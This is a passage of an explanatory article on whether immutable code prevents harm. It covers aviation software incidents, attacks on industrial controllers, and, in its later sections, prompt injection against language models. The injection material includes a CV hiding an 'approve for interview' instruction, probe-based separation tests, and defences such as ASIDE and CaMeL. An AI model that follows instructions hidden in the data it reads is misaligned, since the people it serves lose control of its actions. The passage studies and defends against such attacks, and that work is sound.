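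3. Two protective functions reacted to this apparent danger. One commanded 4° of elevator movement and the other 6°.
4. The elevators moved by 10° and the nose dropped. For nearly two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its cruising height. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

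Each flight computer also had a monitoring channel that repeated the calculation. It detected a discrepancy, but only because the two channels had sampled the readings at slightly different times. Control passed to another computer, which ran the same algorithm on the same readings and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes later.

The ATSB found that the commands were consistent with the computers' operating logic. It never identified what triggered the fault in unit 1, but considered software corruption unlikely. Immutable code would therefore have behaved the same way.

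Eight days after the accident, before changing any code, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then rewrote the algorithm, and all of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. If the program had been in mask ROM, the airline would have needed new chips or computers.

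Even with the flaw, the original code met the certification rules, which allowed a failure of this severity up to once in 10 million hours. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to stop the nose from rising too far in certain rare conditions. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

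On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. In response, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches, because the sensor still gave the same reading. It activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

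Indonesian investigators attributed the crash to the misaligned sensor, the design of MCAS, weak oversight of its certification, and failures in reporting and training (Bellamy, 2019). They concluded that relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable to that sensor's errors, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) counts nine contributing factors in the investigators' report, so the false reading was necessary for the crash but did not cause it alone.

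The same aircraft had flown with the same sensor fault the previous evening. That crew turned off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. Both flights had the same code and nearly the same false reading, and the outcome depended on whether the pilots used a switch outside the program's control.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people (Albright, 2019, *Lion Air 610*). Soon after take-off, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75°, roughly 60° too high, while the other stayed near 15°. MCAS acted on the wrong reading and again pushed the nose down. The Ethiopian report blamed an electrical fault in the sensor, while American investigators thought a bird had probably broken off its vane.

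Nobody had tampered with MCAS, and both aircraft ran the software regulators had approved, but the repair required new software. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019) reports Boeing's claim that its software changes would prevent these conditions from recurring. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more, and activates only once for each high reading.

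### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising over the Gulf of Mexico pitched down without a command from its crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the movement.

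The suspected source was the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. An energetic particle that hits a chip can flip a stored bit, as Rowhammer does, but without an attacker. In this explanation, a particle changed a value inside an ELAC, the computer calculated an elevator position from the wrong value, and the elevator pushed the nose down, which could happen even if all the sensors were accurate.

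The weakness depended on the software as well as the hardware. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, limits the weakness to one type of ELAC running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a program can tolerate flipped bits if, for example, it keeps three copies of each critical value and restores any copy that differs from the others. Daniels, who has developed aircraft software, suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, but he calls this a guess.

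The cause remains uncertain. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French air accident investigators, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a handover from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* describes a lawsuit alleging that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such handovers. The plaintiffs' lawyers point out that the French notice does not mention radiation. The radiation and handover explanations are compatible, since a corrupted value might have caused the handover. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European regulator issued in July 2026, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

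Airlines had to act long before anyone could settle the question. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. If the aircraft and its ELACs could load software, mechanics uploaded the older version. Otherwise they had to replace both ELACs, as they would if the code were immutable.

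But immutable code could also have prevented the problem. L104 was an update, so an ELAC with an earlier version in ROM would never have acquired the weakness, although one built with L104 in ROM would have kept it until someone replaced the computer. Freezing code protects against bad updates as well as malicious ones, but the owner has to freeze the right version. Airbus had introduced L104 partly to improve safety, and apparently nobody knew about the weakness until the JetBlue flight.

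### Valid commands in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They entered the companies' networks with passwords stolen from employees months earlier, then operated the control software remotely to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Some operators watched the mouse pointer move across their screens. The breakers received the same commands that an operator would have sent, and opened as designed.

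The attackers changed firmware only to delay the recovery. They overwrote the code in converters that linked the control centres to substation equipment, so the converters could no longer relay commands to close the breakers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within several hours. Immutable firmware in the converters would not have prevented the outage, but it might have let the operators restore power remotely. Even that is uncertain, because the attackers had also wiped the operators' computers.

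In January 2024, an attack on a district heating company left residents of Lviv without heating. The *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Intel Brief* (2024), from the industrial security firm Dragos, attributes the attack to FrostyGoop, a program that sends commands to industrial equipment over Modbus, which has no password. Dragos received details of the attack from Ukraine's security service. Dragos has only moderate confidence that FrostyGoop was used against ENCO heating controllers, because the evidence is an ENCO device's address in one of the program's configuration files.

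Dragos' *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Impact on OT Systems* (2024) reports that the attackers replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version, then sent Modbus commands, and the controllers began to report inaccurate measurements. According to SecurityWeek, the controllers reported that cold water was hot, so the system stopped heating it and pumped cold water into people's homes.

MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* attributes the false measurements and the loss of heating to the changed parameters, and the operators' loss of monitoring to the older firmware. Dark Reading's *Novel ICS Malware Sabotaged Water-Heating Services in Ukraine* explains that the company's monitoring system did not support the older version.

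Immutable firmware would have blocked the downgrade but not the parameter changes, assuming the newer firmware also accepted unauthenticated Modbus commands. With the downgrade blocked, the operators might have noticed the attack sooner. But a monitoring system that relied on the controllers' measurements would also have shown cold water as hot.

Trout Software's *FrostyGoop malware report* compares this account with a conflicting one from SCADASEC, which cites official Ukrainian sources. SCADASEC puts the damage at 324 heating units instead of more than 600 apartment buildings, and says full heating returned after 13 hours instead of two days. It also questions whether the ENCO devices played the role that Dragos describes. If SCADASEC is right, the Dragos account may be wrong about the chain of events as well as the size of the outage.

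### Two kinds of attack on the same morning in Poland

In a campaign in Poland, the same attackers corrupted firmware at some sites and apparently used ordinary commands at another, which allows a closer comparison of the two methods. On 29 December 2025, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes how they disabled the remote terminal units that let the grid operator monitor and control each site.

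Most of the farms used units made by Hitachi. The attackers logged in to these through a default account and uploaded firmware with 240 invalid bytes at the point where the program starts. The processor crashed when it reached them, restarted and crashed again. On units from another manufacturer, the attackers used default passwords to log in with full privileges and ordered the system to delete all its files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

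The Hitachi failures are the clearest case here of harm that immutable firmware would have prevented. Some of the units supported signature checking, the usual alternative, but nobody had switched it on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it.

It would not have restored all communication, though, because the attackers also targeted the devices that connect older serial equipment to the network. They left the code on these devices intact but reset them to factory settings, changed the password and gave each one an unreachable network address.

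The same morning, a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people lost a steam turbine and its water treatment system. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed this attack only in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. They found a controller on this network at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to reach the plant's internal network.

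They connected to three Siemens controllers there. According to the plant's staff, the attackers put the controllers into STOP mode, which stops their control programs, and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting them. Engineers use both functions in normal work. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, so quickly that no customer lost heat or electricity.

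Corrupted firmware did not interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms, but a few valid commands appear to have stopped a turbine at the heating plant. CERT Polska believes, however, that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms too. The factory reset at the heating plant also erased the controllers' logs, so the evidence that the attackers used STOP mode comes from the staff's memory. If the staff are right, immutable firmware would not have prevented the shutdown. Control programs in ROM might have made recovery faster, since nobody would have had to reload them.

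### Stuxnet and Triton

Two famous attacks did change what controllers were running. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected the Windows computers that engineers used to program Siemens controllers, then added its own instructions to the control programs.

Stuxnet changed only the control programs that a plant's engineers write, not the manufacturer's firmware. Immutable firmware would not have blocked it, because the firmware is designed to accept new control programs. Storing the control programs in ROM would have blocked it, but with the usual loss of flexibility.

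One version of the attack changed the centrifuges' speed by raising the frequency of their motor drives from the normal 1,064 Hz to 1,410 Hz. At other times it lowered the frequency to 2 Hz before returning it to normal. The drives executed the commands because they were valid.

Another version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them while it closed valves to build up pressure inside the centrifuges. The plant's original control program kept running, but it and the operators' screens received the recorded readings instead of live ones. In effect, Stuxnet used new code to carry out the kind of sensor attack that earlier sections described.

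Locking the control program would have kept Stuxnet from making this recording there, but an attacker could still have shown operators false readings in other ways. The screens were on Windows computers, and an attacker who controls such a computer can change what it displays without touching the controller. Stuxnet similarly altered the engineers' software to hide the added instructions when someone inspected a controller.

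In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders gained access to the computer that programmed the Triconex safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Each had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left the switches in the position that allowed it.

The attackers used the manufacturer's protocol to send the controllers a small program. It exploited a flaw in the firmware to gain higher privileges, then altered the copy of the firmware in working memory. Afterwards, the attackers could read and write the controllers' memory and run code on them, whatever position the key was in.

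Triton changed the running copy of the firmware, so ROM would have blocked the change only if the controller ran its firmware directly from ROM. Even then, the attackers could have sent new control programs while the key was in the wrong position. A program that made the controller ignore high pressure would have been dangerous without any change to the firmware.

Nobody knows what the attackers intended to do next. Redundant processors in some of the controllers failed a check on one another, and the controllers shut the plant down safely, which led investigators to the intrusion. The plant lost production, but the harm could have been much worse, because a plant with disabled safety controllers may seem normal until it needs them.

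### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty data file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters depended on some of them. The file came from the security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new files describing suspicious behaviour, so that the software can detect new threats without a change to its code.

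CrowdStrike's own analysis found that a rule in the new file compared 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list into memory it was not supposed to use. Because this part of Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

The flaw had been in the code for months. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program had never read it. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the new file because it had also been written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

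Nobody attacked these computers, and the program on them had not changed that day, so it would have crashed the same way if it had been in ROM. Restarting usually didn't help, because the file was still on the disk and the program read it again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction, and technicians had to delete the file from them by hand. CrowdStrike later changed the code to check the length of the list, which would have been impossible if the code had been in ROM.

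Falcon's detection rules could in principle have been immutable too. That would have prevented this outage, but it would also have made it impossible to update Falcon to detect new attacks.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives the likely result if the device's firmware had been immutable from the day before the incident.

| Case | What changed | Harm | With immutable firmware |
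|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Sensor readings | At least 119 injured | Same |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Sensor readings | 346 dead | Same |
| A320, 2025 | Probably a value in a computer's memory | 22 minor injuries | Probably the same, but avoidable with an older version |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Commands, then converter firmware | About 225,000 customers without power | Same outage, perhaps a faster recovery |
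| Lviv heating, 2024 | Firmware version, settings and reported measurements | Loss of heating for 13 hours to two days | Probably the same outage, perhaps noticed sooner |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Firmware, system files and settings | Loss of remote control | Much less damage, but some devices still unreachable |
| Polish heating plant, 2025 | Operating mode and password, according to staff | Turbine shut down for a short time | Same |
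| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Control program and replayed readings | Damaged centrifuges | Same, unless the control program was also immutable |
| Triton, 2017 | Running firmware in working memory | Plant shutdowns | Firmware change blocked only if the code ran directly from ROM |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Data file | About 8.5 million computers crashed | Same |

Counting the rows can't show what percentage of incidents immutable firmware fails to prevent, because these cases are unusually serious or well investigated, and several are included to illustrate a particular mechanism. A different selection could easily reverse the proportions. For instance, many attacks on home routers and cameras install malicious code on the device, and immutable firmware would block some of them.

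Publicly known incidents also underrepresent the attacks that immutable firmware stops. If an attacker tries to overwrite a controller's firmware and fails because it is in ROM, the plant keeps running and nobody writes a report.

Some failures also go unrecognised. Maintenance was under way at the Polish heating plant on the morning of the attack, and staff first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day. Otherwise, the incident might have been recorded as human error. Attacks that use valid commands are probably easy to mistake for human error, since they leave no altered code.

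These cases show how harm can reach a system whose code has not changed, but not how often it does. Estimating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation or the number of devices attacked. A rate can be calculated for the Qantas accident because airlines record flight hours, but it applies only to one flaw in one family of aircraft, and no attacker was looking for that flaw. Dragos counted about 46,000 industrial devices that were reachable over the internet through Modbus, but nobody knows how many of them attackers have tried to manipulate, or how many have immutable firmware.

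## Language models with fixed weights and instructions hidden in data

Most of the controllers in these incidents read numbers and short commands in a fixed format, but a language model reads ordinary text, in which the same sentence can state a fact, make a request or do both. Companies now connect these models to email, databases and other software, so a sentence that the model treats as a request can lead to an action.

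A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

$$P(\text{next token}) = f_W(\text{all the text so far})$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation, and in this respect an ordinary deployed model resembles a device with immutable firmware.

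A developer writes a system prompt that describes the model's job, a user adds a request, and the surrounding software may add emails, web pages or search results. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that no strict boundary separates the system prompt from the user's input. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in a model's input data and the model follows it as an instruction.

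Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection to memory corruption because the attacker can supply any valid input in both cases. Unlike the voting-machine exploit, prompt injection doesn't need a programming error, because the model is meant to follow instructions written in text.

A model can follow instructions in its data even when no attacker put them there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a model as a simulated email client and told it to summarise some emails and never to act on requests in them. One email, about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model issued the command to send one.

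### A model built into a chip

Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, has made a language model about as immutable as a model can be. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic describes the company's HC1 chip as hard-wired with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. The chip stores the weights in mask ROM, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Switching to another model means changing two metal layers in the chip's design and manufacturing new chips, which takes about two months.

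Taalas calls the HC1 chip a "Technology Demonstrator". In February 2026 developers could try it through an online chatbot and apply for access to a test service, but The Next Platform was still waiting to learn the hardware's price. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy the company and would build Taalas's technology into its own AI accelerators. When the purchase was complete in November, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that AMD had not said when such products would reach the market (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

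Storing the weights in mask ROM prevents an intruder who takes over the server from replacing them with weights trained to misbehave when a secret phrase appears. But the HC1 also contains writable memory, which holds the model's working record of the conversation. When the model reads an email with a hidden instruction, that instruction enters the writable memory, and the fixed weights process it along with everything else.

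The HC1 stores its weights at lower precision than usual, so its answers differ somewhat from those of the same model on other hardware. A particular injection might therefore work on the HC1 and fail on other hardware, or the reverse. Rounding would cause the same difference even if the weights could be changed.

The writable memory can also hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. An owner could use an adapter to make the model less prone to injection without waiting for a new chip, but anyone else who can write to that memory could use one to make the model more prone to it.

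### How a database keeps a value from becoming a command

Databases had a very similar problem, and programmers have a reliable solution to it. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search its catalogue by author. The site writes a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'`

This works for Woolf, but a search for O'Brien produces

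`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so the author's name ends at "O" and the database parses the rest as part of the command. The result isn't valid SQL, so the search fails. The visitor made the database read part of a name as code by accident, whereas in SQL injection an attacker does this on purpose, with text that is valid as a command.

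A parameterised query sends the command and the value separately. The site first sends

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

and the database works out from this alone which table to search and which column to compare. The site supplies O'Brien as the value for the question mark, and the database looks for that name in the author column. The value cannot change the command, because the database never parses it as SQL. A visitor who typed in a complete SQL command would just be searching for an author with a very strange name.

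This protection doesn't depend on whether the database's own code is immutable. It comes from the way the database handles its input.

### Why a language model has no such boundary by default

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating prompt injection and SQL injection as the same problem. His article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs against an employer's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This looks like SQL injection because the candidate's data has become an instruction.

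A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can specify which is which, whereas a language model processes all its input in the same way to predict what comes next. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can put markers around the CV or add a sentence saying that it is only data, but these are more text in the same stream, and their effect on the answer depends on the model's training.

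David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. His judgement is based on how current models work and doesn't rule out a different design that could prevent it. The record so far supports him. Williams-King and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers keep getting past new defences, usually with less effort than the defences took to build.

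People also use the two systems differently. The programmer of the library site knows in advance that the author's name is a value. But someone might ask an assistant to read an email and do whatever the sender needs, which would be impossible if a strict boundary stopped the assistant from acting on requests in the email.

David C therefore suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the information it processes. This resembles the version of Biba's 1977 rule that lowers a program's integrity level when it reads untrusted data, and it has the same drawback. An assistant that has read a stranger's email may no longer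 have the privileges to do much for its owner.

### Measuring whether a model separates instructions from data

Before anyone could build a better boundary, they needed a way to measure the existing one. Zverev and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024. They describe a model as a function $g(s, d)$, where $s$ is the instructions and $d$ is the data. They then take a probe $x$, which is a small unrelated task, and put it first with the data and then with the instructions:

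$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x + d),\; g(s + x,\, d)\big)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the model's answers differ between the two cases, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A model that joins $s$ and $d$ would behave the same way wherever the probe was, so it would score zero. A model that never treated data as instructions would carry out the probe in only one case, so it would score high.

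Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues instead chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one example, the model must classify a comment about a company's product launch as positive, negative or neutral. The comment ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the model's answer, the model has almost certainly followed the request.

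The practical score is the percentage of probes that the model doesn't answer when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instructions. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes in the instructions, and 600 of those 800 in the data, its separation score is $200/800 = 25\%$. A second score, called utility, is the percentage of all probes that the model answers in the instructions, here 80%.

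Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 examples. With the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, separation ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, compared with 56.6% for the older GPT-3.5, possibly because a stronger model can do the assigned task and the probe at the same time.

They then tried three remedies. These are the averages for the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

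| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Telling the model which part is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Adding a prompt found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Only further training brought separation close to 100%, but it made the models worse at following real instructions. Llama-2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on separation and 96.6% on utility once its prompt explained which part was data. But GPT-4 had helped generate the test examples, which may have given it an advantage, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should have ignored.

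These models are now old, and newer ones may score differently. The probes are also harmless questions, whereas an attacker would look for whatever wording works best, so even a high score would not establish that a model is safe. Zverev and colleagues suspected that larger models and more training data would not solve the problem, and that the models' architecture would have to change.

### Marking data inside the model

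In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested a change of this kind. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. Normally, the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email, so the model has to tell the two apart from context.

ASIDE rotates the usual embedding of each data token by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, so $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate according to where they came from. An email client, for example, could label the contents of every email as data. The email's author cannot remove the label through anything they write, because the label isn't part of the text.

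The model was not originally trained on rotated embeddings, so it needs further training. The team trained six models, with 7 to 13 billion weights each, on about 52,000 ordinary examples of tasks and answers, none involving attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation, but with markers around the data and a prompt explaining what the markers meant.

The rotation raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness for most models. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of attacks hidden in data fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test, 15.3% to 8.8% on a second, 45.6% to 28.1% on a third and 45% to 36% on a fourth. The results varied between models, and one model became slightly more vulnerable on the fourth test. When users attacked the model directly, the rotation lowered their success rate by about 9 percentage points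 on two tests and had little or no effect on two others.

Other measurements help explain why the attacks still sometimes work. The team trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data using one model's internal activity. With ASIDE, the classifier was right every time from the first layer onward, so the information about which tokens were data was fully available inside the model. When the researchers gave the hidden instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the model followed them almost twice as often. The rotation makes the model less likely to follow instructions in data, but the same weights process both kinds of token, and nothing guarantees that the model will ignore those instructions. The voting machine's hardware enforced its separation much more strictly.

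Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each hidden instruction had an independent 14.7% chance of working, ten attempts would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. At 4.9%, ten attempts would still give about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, because some wordings work much better than others, but repeated attempts give an attacker no similar chance against a parameterised query.

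ASIDE also relies on the software to label text correctly. If a program marks a stranger's document as instructions, the model will treat it that way. The team tested only single exchanges in which the roles were clear, and did not test general-purpose assistants that have to work out for themselves which text to obey.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts the boundary outside the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the report he requested and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles this request in four steps.

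1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Bob's address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the notes and returns it. This model cannot send emails or use any other tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who is allowed to see it. Before sending anything, it checks this information against a set of rules.

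If someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's calendar, the calendar is unaffected, because the planning model never receives that sentence and the program contains no step that deletes anything. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, because CaMeL fixes the assistant's actions before untrusted text can influence them.

The notes could still contain a false address, and then the plan would send the report to the wrong person. This resembles a data-only attack on an ordinary program. The rules in the fourth step are meant to catch such cases. For example, a rule might require the user's approval before the report goes to anyone who doesn't already have access to it.

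Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees depend on how well someone writes the rules. They also don't cover the content of text, so if the user only wants a summary of a document, an instruction hidden in the document may still make the second model write a false one.

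Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If the user asks the assistant to do everything on a list a colleague emailed, the planning model can't know the steps without reading the email.

ASIDE changes the model and CaMeL changes the system around it, so a developer could use both. Zverev and colleagues call this a promising direction. ASIDE's rotation might make CaMeL's second model less likely to return a value an attacker has dictated, but CaMeL would still have to check the values that model returned.

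### What a false fact can do under perfect separation

Suppose a model separates instructions from data perfectly. In the recruitment example, the hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate then has no effect. But a candidate who invents a degree still gets a higher score, because the employer asked the model to consider the qualifications listed in the CV, and the false entry contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

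The same thing can happen with equipment. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to set a pump to 80% of the maximum pressure on its data sheet. The true maximum is 10 bar, so the pump should run at 8, but someone has changed the figure on the sheet to 15. The assistant sets the pump to 12 bar, which is 2 bar above the true maximum. It obeyed only the engineer, but it acted on false data, as did the drone that fell because of its gyroscope's false readings. Storing the assistant's weights in mask ROM would not have changed the result.

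A parameterised query would not help either, since the database would store an incorrect 15 just as it would the correct 10. CaMeL could block the action if it had a rule against trusting the data sheet, but the assistant would then have to get the maximum pressure from another source.

More separation can't fix this, because the model is only useful if data can influence its output. Zverev and colleagues describe the goal of separation as having instructions determine a function and data serve as its input. A controller's output depends on its readings in the same way, even though its code is fixed.

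In some cases it isn't clear what perfect separation would require. If the data sheet lists 15 bar as the manufacturer's new recommended pressure, this is both a factual statement about the manufacturer and a piece of advice. An assistant told to use the recommended pressure should act on it, though whether the recommendation is genuine is a separate question.

Separation is still worth having, because it greatly reduces what an attacker can choose. Suppose the assistant can control twenty pumps, send emails and delete files. Without separation, anyone who can edit the data sheet can try to make it do any of these things. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to all the model's tools. With perfect separation, the attacker can only choose among the outputs

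$$\{\, g(s, d) : d \text{ is any data the attacker can supply} \,\}$$

for instructions $s$ that somebody else has written. In the example, this means one pressure setting for one pump, and only when an engineer asks for it. That may be enough to burst the pump, but the attacker can't use the data sheet to steal files or send messages to other machines. The engineers also have far less to guard, because they can check one number on the data sheet or limit the pressure that the pump will accept.

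## Tests of defences that check the input or limit the output

Input checks try to keep false data away from the code that acts on it. Output limits stop the equipment before it becomes dangerous, even if the code has already acted on false data. For example, if a data sheet gives a false pressure for a pump, an engineer can check the number before using it, or fit the pump with a relief valve that opens at a safe pressure regardless of the setting. Both defences can protect a device with immutable firmware, but a designer has to build them into the code before manufacture or add them outside the device.

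### Authentication

Message authentication lets a controller confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. In a common method, the sender and receiver share a secret key $k$. The sender numbers each message and uses the key to compute a short tag $t$ from the number $n$ and the content $m$:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, m)$$

The receiver recalculates the message authentication code (MAC) and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag sent with it, or if the message's number is not higher than the last one. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a forged command, and cannot replay an old command because its number is out of date.

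Message authentication would stop many of the forged CAN and Modbus commands described in earlier sections, but it takes up message space and processing time. A four-byte tag uses half of the eight data bytes in a classic CAN message and gives an intruder a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success with each guess. A one-byte tag leaves more room for data, but an intruder sending a thousand guesses a second would get one accepted in about a quarter of a second on average. Someone also has to put the right key into every part, including replacements. If a device's code is in ROM and lacks authentication, the owner can add it only by placing another device in front of the first.

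A valid tag proves where a reading came from, but not that it is true. A gyroscope disturbed by a loudspeaker would put a valid tag on a false reading. The protection also depends on which device adds the tag. Laddaga and colleagues describe two ways to falsify all of a controller's readings: taking over the data concentrator that collects them, or altering the messages between the concentrator and the controller. If the concentrator adds the tags, authentication blocks only the altered messages. If each sensor adds its own, authentication blocks both attacks, but every sensor then needs a key and a processor. Neither arrangement would have stopped the attackers in Ukraine in 2015, who sent their commands through the operators' own software.

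### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects readings outside fixed limits, and a rate check rejects readings that change too quickly. Each requires one or two comparisons per reading. Many industrial sites rely on fixed rules like these to detect faults, according to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017).

The tank from the earlier example has its rim at 10 m, and its controller opens the inlet when the reading is below 6 m. The water rises by 0.05 m per second while the inlet is open, so a rate check could reject any reading that changes by more than 0.06 m in a second. This check would catch a sensor that suddenly reads 5 m low, but not one whose error grows slowly.

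Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, measured how much a range alarm misses. He took recordings of normal operation from a sodium test loop with 143 data channels and altered them in nine ways, each at four levels of severity. The alarm never went off falsely, but it detected nothing at the two mildest levels, where every altered value stayed within its channel's permitted range.

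At the most severe level, where values could go beyond the permitted range, the alarm still detected a median of only 10.9% of altered samples. It did best when the alteration pinned sensors at abnormal values, flagging 83% of those samples. One of the nine alterations imitated an operator making small changes to settings, and the alarm had nothing to check there because it covered only sensors.

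### Redundant sensors and voting

A tank with three level sensors can use the middle reading. If the true level is 6 m and one sensor reads 5 m low, the readings are 6, 6 and 1, and the middle one is correct. Averaging is less safe, because a system that fills the tank until the average reaches 6 m would raise the water to about 7.7 m, which is 1.7 m too high. On Qantas Flight 72, the middle of the three angle-of-attack readings would have been correct even during a spike, but the flight computers averaged two of them.

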